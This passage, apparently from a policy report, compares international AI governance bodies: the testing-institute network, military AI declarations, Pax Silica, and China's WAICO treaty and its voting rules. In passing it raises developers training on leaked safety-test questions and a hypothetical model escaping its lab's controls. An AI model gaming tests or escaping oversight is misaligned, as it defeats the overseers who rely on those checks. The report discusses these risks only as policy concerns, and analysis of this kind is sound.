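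The network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without China's participation. The second exercise covered both languages, and the third covered Mandarin. Australia ran some of the Mandarin tests, and Canada analysed the Cantonese answers.

### Should the network admit it?

The need for secrecy is the best argument for keeping the association out, and may also explain why the group at Bletchley Park was small. Testers use detailed questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and methods for getting round safeguards, that could also help an attacker. Canada's institute has argued for openness in general but for withholding this kind of material. Developers could also train their models on leaked test questions, and good scores would then mean very little. This is a practical concern because two of the association's founders, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, have built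 large models.

It applies much less to the work the network has published. The first exercise used public benchmarks, and the second and third drew mostly on them. Almost all the named models were free to download, and Singapore put the data for the second exercise online. A Chinese researcher can already study or repeat much of this work. Members may well share more sensitive findings in private, and adding a member, especially a rival, could make them more reluctant to do so.

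The association's unclear official standing is a weaker objection to admitting it, since the network accepted France's institute, which is also a grouping of existing public bodies. Foreign institutes would reasonably want to know whether the association can speak for the Chinese government, protect confidential results and get Chinese developers to cooperate, and its loose structure makes this hard to judge. Beijing could largely settle these questions by giving the association a written mandate.

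The main reason to admit China is to develop common tests. If Chinese and foreign institutes measured dangers the same way, each could check the other's claims about a new model, and a company could not choose whichever method made its model look safest. Members can test open-weight Chinese models without Beijing's help, but only after release, which may be too late. Chinese testers would also improve testing in their own languages, since the joint exercises revealed errors in translation and automatic grading that native speakers notice.

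Another reason to admit China is to share warnings about incidents. If a laboratory in Shanghai found that its model had escaped its controls, institutes elsewhere would want to know quickly, and Chinese institutes would want the same warning about a foreign model. This requires a trusted contact and an agreed message format, but not the exchange of test questions. However, the network's published work consists of tests and guidance, and there is no sign that it runs a warning system, so admission alone would not provide one.

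The arguments for secrecy justify keeping China out of tests on weapons and cyberattacks, but not out of discussions about translation, grading or the reporting of results. The network could separate these discussions from the tests, since its members already have very different amounts of access. Kenya's role in the third exercise shows that an institute can write and review tests without running the models. China might refuse such a junior position, and Washington might object to China having even that.

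### A scientific report with Chinese contributors

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, shows that Chinese and Western experts can work together on AI risks. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers decided what to include.

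Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser to the first edition. He also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which therefore already had a link to the project when it co-founded the association.

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the known safeguards work. It recommends no policies. This makes cooperation much easier than in the testing network, because a Chinese contributor needs no access to confidential tests and no government has to accept a rule. The UN's later scientific panel takes a similar approach.

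However, the report can draw only on evidence that companies and governments choose to publish, and they are least likely to publish the results of the most sensitive tests. Chinese and Western experts can therefore agree on what the published evidence shows about a danger while their governments keep separate, and possibly incompatible, measurements of it.

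## Military and supply-chain coalitions

The Global Partnership and the Council of Europe's treaty both leave out military AI. Governments have instead addressed it in separate declarations and summits, some with China's support and some without. Since December 2025 the United States has led Pax Silica, a coalition that tries to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. When its members talk about security, they mainly mean relying less on China for supplies.

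### The American declaration on military AI

The United States proposed its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, at an international summit in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states" to join, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. The State Department released an updated version that November, and 47 states soon endorsed it, as Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The total may have grown in the three years since.

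The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* states that armed forces using AI in war must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight, and that people in a responsible chain of command must remain accountable. It also includes ten practical measures. For example, armed forces should review whether new AI systems are legal, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, including weapons, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

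The declaration bans no weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, described the declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus, though neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

The South China Morning Post noted that China was absent from the list of endorsing countries, which included many American allies. The invitation was open to every state, so China had not been excluded. Libya was among the endorsing countries, so the United States didn't require them to be democracies or close partners.

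It is hard to tell whether Beijing disliked the content or the American sponsorship. In the same week Washington made its proposal, China backed a text on the same subject sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which suggests that sponsorship mattered. But that text was more general, so China may have preferred to promise less.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a Dutch and South Korean "Call to Action", a legally non-binding text that urged governments to prioritize the responsible development and use of military AI. The United States and China both endorsed it, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, puts the total number of endorsing countries at more than 50.

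The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Spain's Foreign Ministry summarises it as a set of principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control, and accountability. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed it. China did not, although it had endorsed the first summit's text. Some later news reports incorrectly say that China endorsed neither.

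Neither the United States nor China signed the final document, "Pathways to Action", at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending had agreed to it. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries. According to RSIS, "Pathways to Action" was the first REAIM text that neither power supported.

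The document's 20 principles are also non-binding. Governments affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They would share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", an exception each government can interpret for itself.

| Text | Endorsing states | China | United States |
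|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 by November 2023 | No | Yes |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Neither the United States nor China appears to have explained in detail why it refused to sign in A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. That tension helps explain why support fell so far among smaller states, but it does little to explain China's refusal, because China had already declined to sign in Seoul, when transatlantic relations were better.

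China has supported only the first and most general of these texts. It attended the later summits but chose not to sign, much as it did with the ministers' statement on frontier AI in May 2024. The United States backed all three texts of 2023 and 2024 under the Biden administration, then declined the next one under the Trump administration. RSIS found it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit. The UN General Assembly has voted on military AI separately.

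### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration had set out its aims for AI diplomacy before the A Coruña summit, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan deals mostly with domestic innovation and infrastructure, but one of its international aims is to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". It says that many of these bodies have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Michael Kratsios had made the same complaint about Chinese companies in 2020.

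The plan's other main international aim is to sell American AI to friendly countries. An executive order issued the same day required the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications. The reasoning is that a country which builds its hospitals or tax offices on American systems will tend to adopt American technical standards and need Chinese suppliers less. White House officials promoted the same idea in New Delhi seven months later.

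Basu argues that the plan's diplomacy consists of opposing China and offers no American agenda for governance. He also points out that the administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff, and that at the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Neither body writes AI rules, but having fewer diplomats and attending fewer meetings makes it harder for the United States to counter China's influence over international rules, as the plan proposes.

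The administration did have a positive agenda, but it concerned trade and industry. Pax Silica became its main diplomatic vehicle.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on AI supply chains. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material for silicon chips.

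ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed the coalition's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. All except Israel had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. Other accounts give a larger founding group. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and lists Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD as guests.

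India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, in the week of the New Delhi summit. Nine or ten more parties, including the EU, joined around the time of a second Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June; reports differ on the number. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, so ITIF probably left out Taiwan.

Unlike the Global Partnership, the group has no published entry test. Bean reports criticism that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, which border the United States and have close ties to its industry. Critics also call the group unfocused, centred on the United States and non-binding, although Bean defends it.

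### What the members have agreed to do

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text, supports the charge that the coalition is non-binding. Governments "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", but accept no duty that another member could enforce. They want to work together on every layer of the AI economy, from energy and mineral refining to chips, data centres and frontier models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". In return, they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

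The declaration does not name China, though overcapacity and dumping are common Western complaints about Chinese industry. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says more directly that the aim is to reduce the world's dependence on China.

Members have since announced several projects, most of them American and at an early stage:

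- The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more.
- In June Helberg announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama, as The National (2026) reported. In August the State Department invited bids, worth up to $50 million each, to build a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, use AI to pick out risky shipments and speed up the rest.
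- A planned technology hub in the Philippines would cover an area of about 3,000 football fields. Tens of thousands of people have protested against it, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or how much the State Department had spent. By mid-November, it had not confirmed that anyone had won the Panama contract.

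On 15 November 2026 ten members (the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. This declaration does not name China either, but it deals with economic coercion and "non-market practices".

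### How it differs from a body that sets safety rules

Unlike safety bodies such as the network of testing institutes, which deal with what a model can do and how to check it, Pax Silica covers who supplies the parts and who may buy them. Its founding declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security but doesn't define the phrase or set any tests or risk thresholds, so a country could carry out everything in it without examining a model.

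The initiative's position is that governments should be wary of regulation. On the sidelines of the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It committed them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Vance had made a similar argument in Paris sixteen months earlier. By writing its own statement, Washington got these governments to endorse that argument, though they took on no legal duties.

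Control over supplies could still affect safety. If a few countries make all the most advanced chips, they can decide who trains the largest models, and could in principle attach safety conditions to sales. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some Indian commentators saw the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The members have announced no such conditions, and by security they mostly mean protection against theft, coercion and shortages.

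### Why governments joined

The members' stated reasons for joining are mainly economic. The EU expected stronger chip supply chains, better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Israel wanted to secure AI infrastructure, protect sensitive technology and depend less on foreign supply chains, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

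Helberg talked more about coercion. When India signed, he presented the declaration as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", in which a supplier threatens to cut off a customer to get its way, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). He was describing American policy. India's reasons may have been more practical, since it gets a place in a group that is planning new factories and mineral projects and can still join Chinese-backed forums.

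Joining Pax Silica does not remove a country's dependence on the United States. In October 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on access to advanced chips. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference of 17 November 2026, a reporter said the rule required licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of the risk that chips would reach China. If that description is right, Washington checks where chips sold to Singapore end up, even though Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and plans supply chains with the United States.

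### China's objections

China reacted mildly at first. At a Foreign Ministry press conference on 12 December 2025, spokesperson Guo Jiakun asked countries to respect fair competition and keep supply chains stable. Twelve days later, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office was harsher about Taiwan's place at the launch summit. Its spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, accused Washington of giving separatists a stage and said that a "democratic supply chain" went against market principles, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

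By the time of the San Francisco Declaration, Beijing was objecting to the coalition itself. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 16 November 2026, spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that leaving China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a large market.

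The economic argument has some force. Building a second set of mines, refineries and factories costs more than buying from the cheapest supplier, and companies that sell less to China have less to spend on research. The members know this and regard the extra cost as insurance against China cutting them off. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely they think that is.

Mao was right that the group is exclusive, but her complaint about ideology fits it less well. Each side also accuses the other of coercion. Helberg presents the coalition as a defence against it, while Guo called the American chip rule "typical economic coercion".

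### From shared values to shared supply

When the Global Partnership began in 2020, its founders appealed to "our shared democratic values". The Pax Silica declaration mentions neither democracy nor human rights. It bases the group on "trust, technological complementarity, shared interests" and a commitment to prosperity, and calls on partners to follow fair market practices. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where voters do not choose the government, could accept these terms without hypocrisy. Both countries have energy and investment capital, which AI companies need.

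Of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration, only Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom also endorsed the 2026 A Coruña principles on military AI. India, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United States did not. A government can therefore be a trusted supplier without agreeing to even voluntary limits on how armies use AI.

Supply only partly explains Pax Silica's membership. China already produces many of the materials and parts that the members want, but the condition of "trust" keeps it out, and under the declaration, members judge who deserves that trust. Most of the founders were also old American allies. The move away from values extends beyond Pax Silica, since the Global Partnership admitted Saudi Arabia two months after Pax Silica began.

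The change still affects China's chances of admission. If every member agreed, the Global Partnership could admit China and continue its reports and databases much as before. Admitting China to Pax Silica would defeat the coalition's purpose, because its members joined to depend less on China.

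## China's own forums and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In November 2026 Mao Ning criticised "exclusive groupings", repeating a complaint that China had put in writing three years earlier. In those three years China moved from publishing principles to founding an organisation by treaty, with headquarters in Shanghai and 38 founding members. The treaty had apparently not taken effect by early December 2026.

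### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. The initiative is a short list of positions for other governments to support, and it created no institution. One position is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. Wu Zhaohui repeated this point at Bletchley Park two weeks later. In the initiative, China also called for tests graded by level of risk, a larger voice for developing countries, and AI that always stays under human control.

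The initiative criticizes the United States in two passages without naming it. One opposes exclusive groups that hinder other countries' AI development. The other opposes monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. The initiative also supports discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

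China and Zambia then convened a "group of friends" at the UN, the usual name for an informal circle of delegations that support a cause. Its subject was AI capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. It followed a General Assembly resolution on the same subject that China had sponsored in July 2024. Delegates from more than 80 countries came to the first meeting, in New York that December. A group of friends has no dues and takes no binding decisions, so attending committed countries to very little.

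Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its topics include computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and training for developing countries. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On the same day, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier, too recently for China to have designed WAICO in response.

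The Chinese government welcomed every country that was "sincere and willing" to help prepare the organisation, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. One of the organisation's main aims was to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and to remove barriers to the movement of talent and data. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that preparations were well under way by June 2026, when the government published a white paper on global governance.

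Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony.

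His presence softened a change in China's position. In 2023 China had supported talks inside the UN about a new institution, but by 2026 it had founded its own. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls this a push to shape global governance outside the UN system. That is legally accurate, since WAICO is not a UN agency, but China still presents it as supporting the UN's work, and the treaty makes that one of WAICO's functions.

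WAICO's supporters also call it the first of its kind. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), an article in the Botswanan newspaper Daily News, makes this claim. The claim is fair if only separate treaty organisations count, because the Global Partnership on AI is six years older but has no founding treaty and operates within the OECD.

### Who signed

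Eight more countries signed about two weeks after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, so one more country must have signed with little publicity.

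| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and three others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
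| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The African names come from ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. They match the count in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), which gives ten African signatories and twelve Asian signatories besides China. TV BRICS, a broadcaster based in Russia, adds Malaysia and Oman. RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists six of its members among the signatories in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

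No signatory identified in these accounts belongs to the OECD or the EU. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela have long been hostile to Washington, while Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil work closely with Western governments on many subjects. Seven signatories belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose leaders issued a statement on AI governance in July 2025, but about four fifths do not. India, a founder of BRICS, does not appear to have signed. Some commentators have nonetheless called WAICO an offshoot of BRICS.

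More than 80 countries had joined the first meeting of the group of friends, and over 100 sent representatives to the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing, but most of them did not sign the treaty. Many governments may welcome Chinese training without wanting to ratify a treaty and pay yearly dues, or may be waiting to see what the organisation does.

### China has ratified, but the treaty does not seem to be in force

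The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. The official text, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence approving the agreement signed in Shanghai on 16 July.

Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had taken the lead in ratifying and that 38 countries had become founding members. The state news agency's report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), quotes him as welcoming more. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also describes China as the first country to ratify.

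The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. There appears to be no public report of a second, so WAICO probably does not yet exist in law. Consistent with this, Guo spoke of a "preparatory process" and of working towards actual operation. China may also still have to deposit its ratification with the treaty's depositary, which is normally required before a ratification counts. Neither the legislature nor Guo gave a date for that.

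The threshold is low enough that the treaty could take effect quickly. Several signatories have parliaments that rarely resist their governments, and ratification by two of them would be enough. Others will take longer, such as Brazil, whose Congress must approve treaties and often takes years. Until a country ratifies, "founding member" describes its intention more than its legal position, so reports in July that WAICO already had 29 member states were premature.

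### What the treaty provides

The fullest public account of the treaty's clauses is by Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

Article 2 lists four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to make AI more accessible in countries that lack it, and to deal jointly with its risks. "Non-discriminatory" is probably the most pointed word, because Chinese officials often use it when they object to export controls that apply to only some countries.

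Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI, so WAICO leaves out armed forces, as the Global Partnership does. The limit excludes less than it might seem to, because police surveillance is usually a civilian activity. The same article then lists what WAICO is to do:

- run a platform that matches members' supply of AI with their demand for it;
- help members build up their skills and capacity;
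- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, so that members' systems work together;
- support joint research and open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify;
- promote global governance of AI and "convergence" with the UN's process;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

Most of this concerns access to AI and trade in it. Safety is among the purposes, but none of the listed functions is to test models, set risk thresholds or report incidents, so a member could take part in all of them without letting foreigners examine its models. The functions also do not mention human rights or democracy.

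The third function could matter most outside WAICO, because when many countries adopt the same technical standards, suppliers who already follow them have an advantage. China has far more AI companies than any other signatory. Magliveras also imagines WAICO producing binding rules, perhaps as principles or guidelines, without a new treaty. That is possible in theory, but the functions he describes are coordinating, sharing and building consensus, and he cites no clause that lets the organisation impose AI rules on its members. For now, WAICO, like the Global Partnership, does not look like a regulator.

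Article 5 creates a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, which makes the decisions, meets in full once a year, and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found nothing about the chairperson's powers. The Council will presumably define them in its own rules of procedure. It can also set up other bodies.

The organization has several sources of money, including yearly dues from members. The dues follow a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of country and another for the least developed. The Council can also take account of a member's wealth. This should be easier on poor countries than equal dues, but the amount each country pays depends on a budget that the Council has not yet set.

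Under Article 9, WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and may earn income from its projects. The Council must approve each gift, and donors may not distort the organisation's aims. The second condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because a large donor can influence an organisation without written terms. If Chinese technology companies paid for the training courses, for instance, the courses would probably teach people to use Chinese systems.

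A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, and must still pay what it owes.

### How the Council would vote

Article 7 requires at least two thirds of the members to attend. They then try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two thirds of the members "present and voting". International bodies usually take that phrase to exclude members who abstain.

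Two thirds of the 29 members is 19.3, so 20 must attend. If 20 come and all vote, two thirds is 13.3, so a proposal needs 14 votes. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many come | Votes to pass if all come | Votes to block if all come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

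In a thinly attended meeting, fewer than half of the members (14 of 29, or 18 of 38) could carry a decision, assuming that nobody abstains.

Magliveras gives lower figures. He calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, short of two thirds. His figure would be right if one of the 20 abstained, since 13 is just over two thirds of 19. He also warns that in an organisation of three members, two could meet and one could decide alone. That would also require an abstention, because if the two members split, the proposal gets only half the votes and fails.

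His underlying worry is still reasonable. If the treaty takes effect with three members, those three could write the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first scale of dues before the other signatories join. Governments that want a say in these decisions therefore have a reason to ratify early.

These rules do not give China a veto like the one each of the five permanent members has in the UN Security Council. In a Council of three, the other two members could outvote it or hold a valid meeting without it. With all 38 members voting, it would need 12 allies to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. In practice it has more power than the rules give it, because it proposed the organisation, provides the headquarters and will probably supply much of the technology. Few members would want to outvote it on anything important.

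### Joining WAICO and joining the Global Partnership

Article 10 opens WAICO to all states, and Magliveras found no criteria for admission. A country that did not sign can apply to join, and the Council decides whether to admit it. The Global Partnership sets conditions for membership, including one on human rights, and every member must consent to a new admission.

A single government can keep China out of the Global Partnership, but no single government can keep the United States out of WAICO if the ordinary voting rule applies to admissions. China could probably find 12 allies to block an American application, but it would have to ask them and explain why an organisation open to all states was refusing one.

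The comparison makes WAICO look better than it should in one respect, because WAICO has no entry criteria and so cannot screen applicants on how they treat their own people. Iran and Sudan, which would both struggle to meet the Global Partnership's human rights condition, signed without difficulty. Governments that think AI rules should protect people from their own state will see this as a serious flaw, while those that simply want every country to take part will see it as an advantage. The UN itself has many members with poor human rights records.

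WAICO is therefore formally open, but in practice it is still a coalition of fewer than a fifth of the world's states. Magliveras expects that some states will never join, and mentions the EU, which already has its own AI law. But that law hasn't kept the EU out of other AI bodies, such as the Global Partnership. Mistrust of China is a likelier obstacle, along with doubt about what a rich country would gain from an organisation designed mainly for poorer ones.

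### Countries that belong to both

Brazil, Serbia and Senegal are members of the Global Partnership and have signed WAICO's treaty. Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, to the Shanghai ceremony. Forum Macao, a Chinese-backed body for trade with Portuguese-speaking countries, emphasized that Brazil was among the founders.

Other signatories have ties to different groups that China is not in. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

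These governments evidently don't think they have to choose a side. Neither organisation's known rules forbid membership of the other. Brazil can comment through the Global Partnership on OECD guidance that European and American companies may follow, and it might get training, cheaper technology and a say in standards for Chinese systems through WAICO. A country that buys from both American and Chinese suppliers also has good reason to know what each group is planning.

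Dual membership is weaker evidence on whether the two groups are converging. Only three of the partnership's 46 countries are in the overlap, and none is among the rich democracies that do most to shape the OECD's work. The three have also only signed WAICO's treaty, so they have not yet had to vote in one forum on something they had agreed to in the other. Their dual membership would be tested if WAICO adopted a standard that conflicted with OECD guidance. Since the guidance isn't binding, a country could probably tolerate the conflict for some time, though its companies might have to build a product in two versions.

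The overlap in membership makes the groups less likely to work in isolation from each other. Brazil, Serbia and Senegal can pass drafts and ideas between them. Under the partnership's consensus rule, any of the three could also object to a text written to isolate China, though it is unclear whether they would use their influence that way.

### A response to exclusion?

The simplest explanation for WAICO is that China founded its own organization after other countries had shut it out of theirs. Some Chinese statements support this. China complained about exclusive groups in its 2023 initiative, and Li made a similar complaint in the speech in which he set out China's plans. By 2025 China had no realistic prospect of joining the Global Partnership or the G7's work on AI, and a government in that position might well start its own organization.

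The dates fit less well with the idea that exclusion led China to build its own forums. The Global Partnership began in 2020, but China didn't publish its initiative until 2023 or propose WAICO until 2025. By then, it was being let into more meetings. Britain had already invited China to Bletchley Park when Xi announced the initiative, and China proposed WAICO between the Paris and New Delhi summits, where it signed the main declarations.

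American chip controls are a better match for China's proposals than its exclusion from the Global Partnership. The United States introduced the broadest controls in October 2022 and had just tightened them when Xi announced his initiative. The initiative's complaint about supply chains and the treaty's emphasis on non-discrimination both concern access to technology, which China would not have gained by joining the Global Partnership. If exclusion was a cause, losing access to chips probably mattered more than being left out of OECD meetings.

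China has also founded international organisations in fields where it already belonged to one. In May 2025, two months before Li's proposal, it signed a treaty with more than 30 other countries to create a mediation body in Hong Kong, although it had long belonged to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, is a closer precedent for the exclusion account. China promoted it after years of complaining that it had too few votes in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, though it was a member of both.

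The second common explanation is that China wants influence. WAICO gives it a place to coordinate rules and standards with dozens of governments before they negotiate elsewhere. Basu, whose work on China's AI diplomacy Magliveras cites, has suggested that Beijing will use it to shape discussions at the UN. Hosting the organisation in Shanghai also helps, since a host can offer jobs, offices and hospitality, and local experts are close at hand. Washington wants much the same from its own coalitions. This explanation is difficult to disprove, because almost any international organisation gives its founder some influence.

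China says it is supplying what poorer countries have asked for. Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", as Daily News reported, and Guo said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for those countries. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that existing efforts are fragmented. The complaint about fragmentation is a little awkward, because WAICO adds another organisation.

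The offer is modest so far. At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Even if all of them went to the other 37 signatories, each would get an average of about 27 a year. That could make a difference to a ministry in Lesotho but hardly any to a country as large as Indonesia. Xi also made the promise on behalf of China, and China could keep it without WAICO.

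China can supply technology and seek influence at the same time. Officials who train on Chinese models may buy them, and may later prefer rules that suit them. The United States reasons in the same way about its export programme. If WAICO is meant mainly to supply poorer countries, it would spend its first budgets on courses, computing and the matching platform, whereas if it is meant mainly for influence, it would start with common standards and joint positions for UN negotiations. It has not yet published a budget or work programme that would show which aim comes first.

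The public record therefore shows that exclusion was one of China's grievances, but not that it led China to found WAICO. Neither the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing nor Guo's statement on ratification mentions the Global Partnership, and Chinese officials do not appear to have linked WAICO to the exclusion in any public document. China might well have founded something similar even if it had joined the partnership in 2020.

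Exclusion better explains why other countries signed. News reports and official statements identify 34 of the 38 signatories. Of these, apart from China, only Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had backed the Bletchley Declaration, and only Brazil, Serbia and Senegal are in the Global Partnership. Most of the rest had never belonged to the smaller groups that write AI principles or test models. Nobody had singled them out for exclusion, as the United States did China. China invited them, which the organisers of those groups had mostly not thought to do.

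## The United Nations track

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres formed the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. The body published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024, nearly two years before governments signed WAICO's treaty. The report found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

### The count of countries left out

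The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, and the ministers' statement from Seoul. The experts checked which countries had endorsed each one and did not count those that took part only through the EU or the African Union.

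| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
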